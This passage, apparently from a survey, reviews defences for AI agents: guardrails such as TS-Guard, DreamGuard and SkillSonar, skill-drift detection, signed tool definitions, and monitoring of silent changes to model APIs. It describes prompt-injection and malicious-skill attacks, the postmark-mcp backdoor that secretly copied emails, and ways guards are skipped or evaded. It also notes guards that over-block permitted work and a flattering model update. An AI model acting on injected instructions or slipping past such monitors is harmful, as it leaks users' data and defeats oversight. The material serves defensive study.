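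The second part of the design, TS-Flow, changes what happens after a bad verdict. Some guardrails end the run. TS-Flow gives the guard's analysis to the agent, which then chooses another action. Mou and colleagues compared this with LlamaFirewall, a guardrail that ends the run, using TS-Guard as the judge in both. On AgentDojo they found:

| Agent | Response to an unsafe call | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed |
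|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | End the run | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o | Give feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No guard | 17.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | End the run | 1.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Give feedback | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Feedback gave almost the same protection and let the agents finish more of their work, though the comparison is imperfect because LlamaFirewall also ran a separate injection filter. GPT-4o completed more tasks with feedback than with no guard, since injections no longer diverted it. As with LeanGuard's denials, the reasons mattered. On ASB's indirect injections, the attack success rate against the Qwen agent fell from 86.5% to 7.0% with the full analysis, but only to 26.0% with the bare label. The paper acknowledges that the agent can still ignore or misunderstand the feedback.

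TS-Guard was less effective against malicious skills. *Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reduced the attack success rate only from 47.7% to 41.2% on one set of malicious skills. This result comes from a single run. A plausible reason for the small reduction is that TS-Guard learned to look for harmful requests and planted instructions, whereas a bad step in a skill can look like part of the procedure the user wanted. Lijun Li and Jing Shao worked on both this paper and the TS-Guard paper, so a rival team's bias is an unlikely explanation.

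### DreamGuard: predicting where a run is heading

A series of actions can cause harm even when each one looks routine. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to the folder. Together, these steps publish a confidential document. Before each action, the paper's guard tries to estimate what state the action would lead to and how risky that state is.

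A language model first turns the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A small network keeps a fixed-size summary of the run so far and predicts how the action would change that summary. It then produces one score for immediate danger and another for danger that is building up, without writing out the future in words. In the training data for the second score, the hazardous step and the step before it are labelled 1, two steps before the hazard is 0.51, three steps before is 0.26, and all earlier steps are 0.

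At run time the guard combines three pieces of evidence: the immediate score p₁, a running average p₂ of the build-up score, and the average p₃ of that score over the last few steps. It uses a "noisy-or" rule, which in its standard form, with weights w, is

S = 1 − (1 − w₁p₁)(1 − w₂p₂)(1 − w₃p₃)

If the three weighted terms are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, then S is 0.66, so several weak signs can add up to a strong one. The guard blocks the action if the immediate score exceeds one threshold, holds it if S exceeds another, and otherwise lets it run.

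The researchers set the thresholds using runs known to be safe. For the "hold" threshold, they record the highest value of S in each run and sort these values from lowest to highest. With 99 runs and a target false alarm rate of 5%, they would take the 95th value. About 5% of future safe runs should then trigger an alarm, if they resemble the calibration runs.

DreamGuard's results show how important that condition is. Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated the guard on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, and applied the same thresholds to three others.

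| Benchmark | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |
| ASB | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |

Even the SafetyDrift figures are less reliable than they look. For every guard in that test, the shares of safe and unsafe runs flagged are multiples of 1/27, so the test probably contained 27 safe and 27 unsafe runs, and 3.7% would be a single false alarm. An unsafe run counts as flagged even if the alarm comes after the harm. The guard raised its alarm before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs on SafetyDrift, but in only 34.8% on ASSE-Security. These figures exclude alarms on the hazardous action itself, which would still be in time to stop it. The average early warning on SafetyDrift came 3.6 steps ahead, but the training labels marked at most three steps before a hazard as risky, so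 the guard may partly have learned to recognise certain kinds of task.

The researchers also ran DreamGuard live, on 100 cases with simulated tools and GPT-5.1 as the agent. It achieved a safe outcome in 35 of 48 unsafe cases, compared with 32 for TS-Guard and 9 with no guard. The three-case lead over TS-Guard is too small to establish that DreamGuard is better. With either guard, the agent completed 47 of 52 harmless tasks, compared with 49 without one. The target false alarm rate for this test was 60%, but DreamGuard clearly did not disrupt 60% of the harmless tasks. The calibrated rate is therefore a poor guide to a new setting, and an operator would need to recalibrate on safe runs of the company's own skills.

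DreamGuard's clearer advantage is speed. It averaged 25 milliseconds per decision, while GuardAgent, which uses a language model to reason about each action, took five to seven seconds. Over 100 tool calls, DreamGuard would take a few seconds in total and GuardAgent around ten minutes.

### SkillSonar: a guard inside the agent

Unlike the guards described so far, which run outside the agent, Yang and colleagues' SkillSonar is itself a skill. The agent loads this written policy and applies it to its own actions, so a company can install it without changing the runtime and edit it like any other document.

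The policy sorts actions into four levels of risk. Routine steps go ahead. Before steps that are probably harmless, such as editing a file the task covers, the agent narrows the action or states its scope. For riskier steps, such as sending data or touching sensitive files, it must justify the action against the user's request and sometimes ask the user. It must refuse actions clearly outside the task, such as secretly copying credentials, and look for a safer way to finish.

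To test the guard, Yang and colleagues built 206 malicious skills from harmless skills for 15 ordinary tasks. One agent rewrote a skill to add a harmful behaviour, a second agent used the skill, and a third read the record and reported whether the harm had occurred. The loop repeated until an attack worked or the attempts ran out. The researchers sorted the attacks into six families and set aside two: abuse of permissions, and theft or leakage of private data.

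They then improved the guard automatically. A language model edited the policy in response to its failures, and a search procedure chose which versions to test and edit further. Each version's score was one minus the attack success rate, plus a small term that rewarded completed tasks and penalised token use and requests for confirmation. The search used 95 of the malicious skills and 11 harmless tasks, and tried about 31 versions.

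The researchers ran the final version ten times in Claude Code with the model GLM-5. "Known" families are those the search had used, though the test cases were new.

| Protection | Attack success, known families | Attack success, new families | User's task, known | User's task, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 60.6% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Safety paragraph in the system prompt | 41.4% | 48.9% | 78.3% | 80.7% |
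| Permission preset that asks before edits and tool calls | 12.2% | 7.3% | 65.0% | 71.5% |
| SkillSonar | 10.4% | 11.5% | 77.9% | 71.5% |

The two task columns give the average score for completing the user's original task while the malicious skill was active. SkillSonar stopped most attacks, including ones from the two new families, but Claude Code's ordinary permission preset stopped slightly more attacks from those two families and lowered the task score by the same amount. SkillSonar's effect varied with the model. With GPT-5.4, attack success on the known families fell from 58.8% to 1.9%, but the task score fell from 73.1% to 53.3%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the task score barely changed, but 25.4% of attacks from the new families still succeeded.

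SkillSonar is not independent of the agent it guards. The model that proposes an action also judges it, with the malicious skill and the guard's policy in the same context window. If the skill persuades the model that uploading a file is part of the task, the model may reach the same conclusion when it applies the policy. The researchers list three ways in which the guard failed: the agent never read it, read it but did not apply it to the harmful step, or applied it wrongly. A hook avoids the first two failures because the runtime calls it regardless of what the agent has concluded.

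The first failure was the usual outcome unless the researchers intervened. A request to file expenses, for example, has no obvious connection to a safety policy, so the agent may not select the guard. When the researchers left the choice to the agent, 40.0% of attacks from the known families and 58.2% from the new ones succeeded, close to the rates with no guard. The results in the table depend on an added instruction to call SkillSonar before doing anything else. Yang and colleagues call this a "soft" protocol because nothing forces the agent to obey.

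A separate guard model such as TS-Guard is harder to override because the agent cannot skip it. However, it reads much of the same text as the agent and may make some of the same errors. Scores on fixed test sets overstate how well any guard protects against attackers who adapt to it. Attacks adapted to SkillSonar succeeded 22.9% of the time.

### How false blocks accumulate

A false positive rate that looks small for one tool call can be large for a whole run. If a guard wrongly blocks each harmless call with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in *n* harmless calls is

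1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1% per call, a run of 100 harmless calls has a 63% chance of at least one false block.

| False positive rate per call | 20 harmless calls | 100 harmless calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% |

To keep the risk of any false block at 5% over 100 harmless calls, a guard could wrongly block only about one harmless call in 1,950. None of the guards described above has shown a rate that low. At TS-Guard's 7% false-block rate on AgentDojo, a run of ten harmless calls would more likely than not include a false block, though AgentDojo contains far more injections than ordinary work does.

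In practice, a guard's errors are not independent. A guard that wrongly blocks the way the expense skill sends its spreadsheet will probably do so every month, and again when the agent retries the call. Other skills may never trigger a false block. This clustering leaves the average number of false blocks unchanged but concentrates them in fewer runs, so fewer than 63% of runs would have one. Employees who use an affected skill, however, would encounter a false block nearly every time.

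Published rates also use different units. TS-Guard's rate is per call, while DreamGuard's is per run and so already includes the accumulation across calls. A guard that flags 4% of runs would interrupt a company's agents far less often than one that flags 4% of calls.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how false blocks affect task completion by simulated household robots. A GPT-4o agent was given 300 safe chores, first with no guard and then with each of several guards. Without a guard, it completed 64.77% of them. The last column gives the predicted completion rate for each guard, which is 64.77% multiplied by the share of chores not blocked. This prediction assumes that a false block always ends the task, and that chores the agent would have completed are as likely to be blocked as those it would have failed.

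| Guard | Safe chores blocked | Chores completed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, fixed rules on each action | 3.36% | 63.76% | 62.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, plan and image | 11.71% | 57.86% | 57.2% |
| EMBGuard, plan and image | 19.40% | 50.50% | 52.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, plan only | 21.67% | 53.00% | 50.7% |
| EMBGuard, plan only | 31.10% | 45.82% | 44.6% |
| RoboSafe, model-written rules on each action | 91.00% | 11.33% | 5.8% |

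This calculation comes within about two percentage points of the result for five of the six. Wang and colleagues also conclude that excessive blocking is the main reason guarded agents finish fewer safe tasks. RoboSafe does better than predicted, perhaps because it can propose a corrected action after a block, but its agent still completes only one chore in nine, too few to be useful. The same calculation applies to any agent whose task ends when an action is blocked, even though an agent filing expenses is very different from a robot in a simulated kitchen.

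Narrower checks can interfere much less. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested checks, mostly rule-based, that look for ordinary mistakes such as a missing argument, a skipped step or a pointless call. When a check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries again. If it keeps failing, a person receives the full history. The checks repaired 19.9% of the agents' failures, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. But they are designed to catch an agent's own mistakes, so they could miss an email that sends the trip folder to a dishonest colleague if the call has all its arguments.

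## Detecting a change in the skill, its tools or its environment

A guardrail checks one action at a time. If the agent's actions still break no rule, the guardrail won't alert the operator that the expense skill's author rewrote it last week, or that the exchange-rate service now quotes euros per krone. Drift detectors look for these kinds of changes.

### What counts as drift

Every drift check has four parts: a recorded reference x₀, the present state xₜ, a measure d of the difference between them, and a threshold θ. The check raises an alarm when

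d(xₜ, x₀) > θ

For the expense skill, the reference could be its folder on the day the company approved it. The present state would then be the same folder today, and the measure would be the number of files that differ. With a threshold of zero, any edit raises an alarm. If the company instead compared how many emails the agent sends each month, it would need a threshold high enough to allow for busy months.

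The changes a check can find depend on what it measures. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, after changes to tools that left their meaning intact, such as renamed fields, examples that still used the old names, and extra tools in the list. A check that compared only what the tools do would have found no difference, yet the changes caused faulty tool calls. A program that checks a call's format could detect most of these faults.

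*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) lists four sources of drift: new model versions, changes in a tool's description or responses, revisions of protocols such as MCP, and skills that behave differently across projects or models. Sorting drift by what changed is more practical for an operator, because that determines the reference to compare against.

| What changed | Example with the expense skill | Possible reference |
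|---|---|---|
| The skill or a tool | The author adds a line to SKILL.md | Fingerprints of the approved files |
| The world the skill relies on | The exchange-rate service moves | The skill's assumptions about that service |
| The model | The provider replaces the model | The model version in use at approval |
| The agent's behaviour | The agent stops asking before it sends mail | Records of earlier runs |

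A check before the agent starts work can find an edited file or an address that no longer works. The effects of a new model, like other changes in behaviour, show up only in what the agent does.

Drift is a persistent difference from the skill's reference, whether or not it breaks a rule. If the expense agent starts sorting receipts by date instead of amount, it has drifted, even though no rule forbids this. An agent that has always copied in an outside address violates company policy but hasn't drifted. Similarly, a formula that was already wrong on the day of approval is an error, but the skill still matches its reference. A single odd run, such as one in which the agent opens the same receipt five times, is an anomaly and becomes drift only if the difference persists. If the author corrects the wrong formula, that improvement is also drift, so the alarm is accurate, and someone has to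 look at the change to learn that it is welcome.

### Fingerprints and pinned versions

The simplest way to detect an altered file is to compare hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's contents. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing a single character produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A runtime could store the hash of every file in the expense skill when the company approves the skill, recalculate the hashes each time the agent loads it, and stop if any differ. The check has to include the scripts, because the agent can run a script without reading it.

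The skill format does not require any of this. Li and colleagues point out that runtimes read a skill's instructions, reference files and scripts without comparing them with the version the user approved. Some files outside the skill's folder also matter. Agents read standing instructions at startup from files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, and a skill that can write to the disk can edit them. Such an edit affects later sessions that never load the skill, but every hash in the skill's own folder still matches. A complete reference would include these files.

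A hash check detects a change after it has reached the user's machine, whereas pinning prevents the change from arriving. A pinned installation stays on one version, such as 1.0.15, until someone deliberately changes it. The version number is only a label that the publisher assigns, so a careful operator pins the hash too. The drawback is that a pinned skill does not receive fixes, including security fixes.

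The operator eventually has to accept a new version of the skill, which requires new approval. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) proposes that a hub treat every update as a new submission. Before the update replaces the existing skill, the hub would recheck its source, the integrity of its files, how it follows from earlier versions, and whether its meaning, dependencies or permissions have changed. A company can apply the same procedure to the skills it installs.

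A hash shows that a file changed but not what the change does, so the protection depends on the review. The Moltbook skill, which checked for a new version every few hours, would have needed a fresh review after each update. An owner in that position would probably soon approve updates without reading them or turn the check off.

### The postmark-mcp rug pull

A rug pull is an attack in which a provider makes a tool malicious after users have approved it. *MCPXKIT* (2025) credits the security company Invariant Labs with first describing the attack and notes that code review misses it because the harmful behaviour appears only after deployment.

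The best-documented case is postmark-mcp, a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. It let agents send email through MCP using Postmark, a commercial mail service. The security company Koi, which found the attack, reports that fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every message to the developer's address. The agent was told only that the email had been sent. Postmark says it had no involvement with the package, which imitated its name, and had not published an MCP server on npm. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a record in a public database of faulty and malicious packages, also traces the malicious code to version 1.0.16.

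Koi's account of how much trust the package had earned is less certain. It describes a tool that can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. The Hacker News (2025) dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September 2025, but according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the developer uploaded the package only on 15 September. If so, the clean versions spanned about two days. Koi acknowledges that its estimate of 300 organisations leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day is a guess, based on the assumption that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. Koi sells software that detects such changes, so it has a reason to stress the danger.

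Pinning would have protected anyone who installed a clean version and stayed on it. A hash check would have raised an alarm at the backdoored version, 1.0.16, but also at every update before it. A user who installed the first of the fifteen clean versions and followed each update would have received 14 false alarms and one real one, a precision of about 7%. Comparing the last two versions line by line would have revealed a single new line with an unfamiliar email address, but a user who accepted the fifteenth alarm without checking the change would have missed it.

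Neither measure would have helped a user who first installed the package after 17 September, because the reference would have contained the backdoor and the installed files would have matched it. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but this did not affect copies that were already installed.

### ETDI: signed definitions and renewed approval

MCP does little to help a client notice a rug pull. When the client (the part of the agent's software that connects to MCP servers) starts, each server sends it a list of tools with their descriptions and inputs. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) explains that clients typically store the user's approval under the tool's name and do not check the full definition again before each call. In the paper's example, a tool called "Daily Wallpaper" asks for permission to use the internet and change the desktop picture. Weeks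 later, its provider changes it to search the user's Documents folder for financial files and upload them. The tool's version number is still 1.0, so the client doesn't ask the user again.

ETDI, which stands for Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, is their proposed extension of MCP. The provider writes a definition containing the tool's name, description, inputs and outputs, version and required permissions, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. Any change to the definition requires a new version and a new signature. The client compares what it receives with what the user last approved:

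| What the client receives | What it does |
|---|---|
| A definition with an invalid signature | Rejects the tool |
| A tool it has no record of | Asks the user |
| The approved version with the same hash | Continues |
| The approved version with a different hash | Logs possible tampering and asks the user |
| A newer version | Asks the user |
| An older version | Follows a policy to allow it, warn or block it |

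After approval, the client stores the new version, hash and permissions as the next reference.

The signature stops a stranger from passing off a tool as someone else's, but it does little against a rug pull, where the attacker is usually the provider and holds the key. Protection then depends on asking the user to approve the tool again. For postmark-mcp, the prompt would have shown that version 1.0.16 was available with a valid signature from the same developer, and most users would have had no reason to refuse. Even a careful reader of the tool's definition would have found nothing wrong, because the update changed neither the tool's purpose nor its permissions.

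The published pseudo-code has a smaller gap in how it handles older versions. Unless the policy blocks an older version, the client stores it as the approved reference. An attacker could therefore offer an old, properly signed version with a known flaw and have the client approve it. A sensible policy would block older versions unless an administrator asks for one.

Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that these prompts have to balance security with usability, and that the extension is useful only if both providers and clients adopt it. They have published a prototype, but no measurements of how many attacks it stops or how users respond to repeated requests.

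### Tools that run on someone else's server

A hash covers only what the client can read. The postmark-mcp package ran on its users' machines, so the malicious line was in files they could inspect. If the developer had run the tool on his own server, he could have added the same line there without changing any files on theirs.

*MCPThreatHive* (2026) notes that MCP has no way to pin even a tool's description, which the client can see, to a version or a hash, so a server can behave entirely differently after an audit. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) add in *MCP-38* that a client trusts a server based only on its address or its location on disk. They recommend signed tool lists and packages that users request by hash.

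ETDI also allows a definition to include a hash of the server's API contract, a formal list of the operations the server accepts and the format of its responses. If the provider adds an operation or renames a field, the hash changes and the client asks for approval again. But the code's behavior can change without changing the contract. For example, a server could start sending each email to an extra recipient or invert the exchange rate it quotes. ETDI requires providers to issue a new version whenever a tool's functionality changes, but a dishonest provider can ignore this rule without the client being able to tell.

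The same limit applies to web pages that a skill sends the agent to read. In Air Security's experiment, the payload arrived on a documentation page after review, so every file in the approved skill kept its original hash. A company could save a copy of such a page and have the agent read that instead, but a saved copy is useless for information that has to be current, such as exchange rates.

### Skills that go stale

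Many changes outside a skill involve no attacker. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, uses the term "environmental drift" for outside changes that make a skill fail, and finds that current systems have almost no way to detect them before they cause trouble.

Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Repo2Skill-Evo*, measured how much of a skill a single software release can make obsolete. They wrote skills for 57 public software projects, then marked every line that the official changes in 105 later releases had made wrong. The median set of skills for a project contained 92 such lines, with a range of 5 to 375. The researchers deliberately chose releases that affected the skills, so these figures don't measure how often releases do so. The study does show that an agent gets no warning when a skill is stale, and still finds, loads and follows it.

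Pinning makes this problem worse in one respect, because the skill stays the same while the services it uses change. The longer a company leaves the expense skill untouched, the more likely it is that an address or field name in it no longer works.

### How contract SkillGuard works

*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* treats drift as a broken environment contract, meaning that an assumption the skill depends on no longer holds. It uses this definition because most alarms would be useless if a monitor raised one every time a web address, version number or setting in a skill changed. For example, the version number in "tested with Excel 2021" can go out of date without affecting anything, but a script may fail to run if the version of a package it needs changes.

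The paper's detector, contract SkillGuard, begins by finding mentions of the outside world in the skill. One pass uses fixed text patterns in 15 families, including web addresses, package versions, environment variables and configuration files. A language model then reads the skill for assumptions that fit no pattern, such as the format of a service's answer. The model also labels each mention operational, if the skill relies on it, or incidental. With Qwen3.6-Plus as the model, a typical skill yields 22 records. For the expense skill, some of them might be:

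| Text in the skill | Type | Label | Monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| The script requests `/v1/latest` from the rate service | API path | Operational | Yes |
| The script needs version 3.1 of a spreadsheet package | Version | Operational | Yes |
| "Tested with Excel 2021" | Version | Incidental | No |
| A link to a tutorial on travel expenses | Web address | Incidental | No |

Each record is a contract c = (t, r, v, e), where t is the type, r the role, v the value and e the passage in which it appears. A known change in the world is an event d = (t′, o, n, s), with a type, an old value, a new value and a source such as a changelog. Contract SkillGuard reports a violation when

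match(c, d) = [r = operational] ∧ compatible(t, t′) ∧ (exact(v, o) ∨ tok₂(v, o) ∨ typed₁(t, v, o))

is true. In words, the skill must rely on the value, the contract and the change must be of compatible types, and the contract's value must resemble the old value that has gone out of date. The values count as similar if they are the same or one contains the other, if they share at least two meaningful parts, or if they share one part and a stricter test of type is met. Before comparing them, the program removes differences that don't matter, such as surrounding punctuation.

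Suppose the rate service announces that `/v1/latest` has become `/v2/latest`. The old value equals the value in the contract, both are API paths, and the script relies on the path, so the detector raises an alarm. If the path appeared only in a note about how the script used to work, it would have been labelled incidental and excluded before any comparison.

Often nobody supplies a list of changes, in which case Contract SkillGuard checks the operational values against live sources, such as package registries and the responses of web addresses. It can detect only changes that are visible in those sources. The inverted exchange rate would probably go undetected, because the address still responds, the field may keep its name, and no registry records which way round a service quotes its rates. According to the paper, the detector can miss assumptions that are implicit or that show up only when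 the skill runs.

### How well it detects drift

The researchers built DriftBench, a set of 880 test pairs, each combining a skill with a change or a supposed change. A language model invented the change in 174 pairs, and the changes in another 107 came from real registries and changelogs. The remaining 599 were controls in which nothing relevant had changed. People checked a random fifth of the pairs and corrected details in 14, but reversed no verdicts on whether drift had occurred.

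Contract SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the 599 controls, which is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to 0.6%. But many of the controls were easy, since the skill was identical in 49 and differed only in formatting in 300. The other 250, in which a value changed without affecting the skill, were harder, and for these alone the upper limit is 1.5%.

Recall varied much more, and depended on the model that read the skills. It was 76% with Qwen3.6-Plus, 62% with DeepSeek-R1, 57% with DeepSeek-V3.2, 54% with GLM-5.1 and only 24% with Qwen3-235B. The paper compares the best of these results with other methods:

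| Method | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison of old and new values | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Automatic probes of every value, without contracts | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| Scan for outdated packages | 11% | 80% | 10% |
| Contracts extracted in a single pass by a model | 45% | 100% | 0% |
| Contract SkillGuard | 76% | 100% | 0% |
| Simulated trial run of the whole skill | 100% | 100% | 0% |

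The probes did badly because they also tested links to documentation, examples and badges. This supports sorting mentions before checking them, although the exact gap is uncertain. The precision, recall and false positive rates of the probes and the package scan imply different proportions of drifted and unchanged skills, so they cannot all come from the same set of cases. The trial run is an ideal that assumes a complete working copy of the environment, with test accounts for every service.

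The 76% is also based on fewer cases than the size of the benchmark suggests. The paper's breakdown by type of change covers 42 cases, of which the detector found 32. Some of these cases are of types that appear only in the invented part of DriftBench. Qwen3.6-Plus proposed the invented changes, which may have made them easier for it to recognise than for the other models.

In a separate test, two people labelled 200 mentions by hand. Of the mentions the detector had called operational, 89.5% were, and it had recognised 83.4% of all operational ones. A wrong label causes a false alarm only if the mentioned value also changes, which helps explain why the detector raised no false alarms even though about a tenth of the mentions it called operational were not. Missing an operational mention is more serious, because the detector never checks it. Missing patterns also leave mentions unchecked.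 Expanding the pattern families from 7 to 15 raised the share of real-world changes that patterns alone could catch from 45% to 78%.

The live study is the best guide to how the detector would do in use. The researchers took 49 real skills and recorded which had drifted before they ran it. The result, with no list of changes to work from, was:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
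| Drifted skills | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Unchanged skills | 2 | 25 | 27 |

Precision was 86% and recall was 55%. An alarm was usually worth investigating, but a pass was weak evidence that a skill was free of drift, since 10 of the 35 skills that passed had drifted.

When the researchers rechecked the two false alarms, they judged both to be genuine drift, but kept the original figures as their main result. That was the right choice, because one alarm concerned a documentation page that had moved to a new address, which is the paper's own example of a change that may be harmless.

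### Using a failed contract to repair a skill

A failed contract contains the outdated value, the passage where it appears and, if known, the new value. Contract SkillGuard gives this information and the skill to a language model, which drafts two corrected versions. The system accepts the first version that contains every new value and none of the old ones. This check confirms that the model replaced the values, but not that the skill works.

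| What the model received | Skills repaired | Attempts per skill |
|---|---|---|
| Only the statement that the skill was stale | 2 of 20 (10%) | 1 |
| A plain description of the change | 12 of 20 (60%) | 1 |
| Repeated rounds of self-correction | 16 of 20 (80%) | 3 |
| The failed contract | 25 of 32 (78%) | 1 |

Knowing what has changed makes a large difference. The information may not need to come as a contract, since a contract's advantage over a plain description could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

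The 32 skills in the last row appear to be the 32 drifts that the detector had found, so the 78% leaves out those it missed. Converted into whole cases, the paper's results for Qwen3.6-Plus are:

| Type of change | Cases | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Version number | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Move to a new API | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Dependency | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Configuration | 9 | 6 | 5 |
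| Discontinued feature | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Data format | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Authentication | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 42 | 32 | 25 |

Overall, the system repaired 25 of 42 stale skills (60%). It did worse in a smaller trial of live monitoring, where the detector found 8 of 11 drifted skills and the system repaired 3.

Contract SkillGuard repairs skills well when one value replaces another, but poorly when the procedure has to change. For example, if the rate service stops accepting a fixed password and requires the script to log in for a temporary pass every hour, the skill needs extra steps and the script needs new code to renew the pass. Contract SkillGuard repaired none of the three authentication cases in the test, even when the model received a full description of the change, though three cases are too few to estimate a repair rate.

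Larger updates are hard even when models are told exactly what has changed. Duan and colleagues gave six models the official record of each software release, asked them to update the skills, and scored the results by F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either one is low. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 69.7%, and the weakest, MiniMax-M2.5, scored 29.9%. GPT-5.4 changed 74.6% of the stale lines, but little more than half of the lines it changed were ones the release had shown to be stale. MiniMax-M2.5 was more selective and left more than three-quarters of the stale lines unchanged. On the 20 hardest releases, telling the models which files to correct raised the average score from 32.8% to 45.0%, so finding the right file is only part of the difficulty.

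Automatic repair also gives attackers a new way to change a skill. Someone who took over the page where the rate service announces changes could publish a false address, and the repair would write it into the expense skill. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* recommends that people review repairs before using them in production, especially those that affect authentication. A company that checks hashes will have to approve a repaired skill again anyway before the agent can load it, because the skill no longer matches its approved hashes.

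## Detecting a change in the agent's behaviour

The agent can start to act differently even when every file in the expense skill still matches its approved hash. The provider might have altered the model, the agent's behaviour might have shifted over months of runs, or an instruction might have been lost during a long session. Behaviour also varies between runs when nothing has changed, so a detector that monitors it needs a threshold above zero.

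### A changed model under the same name

A company that uses a model through an API requests it by name and version, and expects the same model to answer each time. The provider can still change what runs behind that name by retraining the model, adding instructions, switching to a compressed copy that costs less to run, or introducing a fault in its servers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, a problem OpenAI's pre-release tests had not caught.

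The company could run the expense skill on a fixed folder of old receipts every day and compare the spreadsheets. That would test what the company cares about, but each run costs money, and a small change in the model may not affect the few cases in the folder. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much cheaper method. Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities along with the answer. The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities.

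These numbers fluctuate even if the model stays the same, because the provider processes each request together with other customers' requests and on varying hardware. The test therefore compares averages from two sets of replies. If ā_i and b̄_i are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the two sets, and there are *k* tokens, the difference is

S = (1/k) Σ |ā_i − b̄_i|

Suppose two tokens averaged −0.4 and −1.6 last week and average −0.9 and −1.1 this week. Each has moved by 0.5, so S is 0.5. To check whether chance could explain this, the test pools all the replies, repeatedly splits them at random into two sets, and recalculates S for each split. If fewer than 5% of the splits give an S of at least 0.5, the two weeks' replies probably come from different distributions.

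In the laboratory, the researchers altered five small open models in 58 ways each, some as slight as one step of further training on a single conversation. They measured each detection method by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen changed case higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915, a multiple-choice algebra quiz 0.878, and a comparison of longer written answers 0.670. The lead over the quiz is within the margin of error, but at GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $332 with the quiz.

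### What 189 endpoints showed

The researchers then checked 189 endpoints, each one model as offered by one provider, hourly for more than four months. Each hour they calculated S between two adjacent windows of 24 samples, roughly the past day and the day before. They flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of 2.7.

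The rule has to be this strict because the study made so many comparisons. It observed the endpoints for a combined 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hours. Testing every hour at the usual 5% significance level would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms even if no provider had changed anything.

The rule flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three concerned open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable because anyone can download them. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. Nobody has confirmed any of the 37. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Some alarms may be unimportant. In one case the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a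 superficial change in how the provider splits text into tokens.

The live rule can miss changes that the laboratory test would find. A fault like Anthropic's, which affects only some requests, has less effect on the average. If 16% of replies shifted by 3.0 and the rest stayed the same, S would be about 0.5, half of what the rule requires. Comparing adjacent windows also detects a sudden replacement better than a gradual one. If a provider moved its traffic to a new model over several weeks, each day would look much like the one before.

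Availability is a bigger limitation. Of the 710 endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, only 164 returned log probabilities. The 2026 paper by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues removes this requirement with a method called B3IT, which needs only the token that the model writes. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place, and sends them at a temperature close to zero. Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness the model uses in choosing a token. If the model's raw scores for the two tokens differ by δ, and no other token comes close, it chooses the first with probability

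p = 1 / (1 + e^(−δ/T))

where T is the temperature. At a tie, δ is 0 and p is 50%. Suppose that a change to the model moves δ to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, p rises only to 51%, which would take thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99%, and a few dozen samples are plenty. If one token is already well ahead, the model writes it every time at low temperature, both before and after the change, so the prompt reveals nothing.

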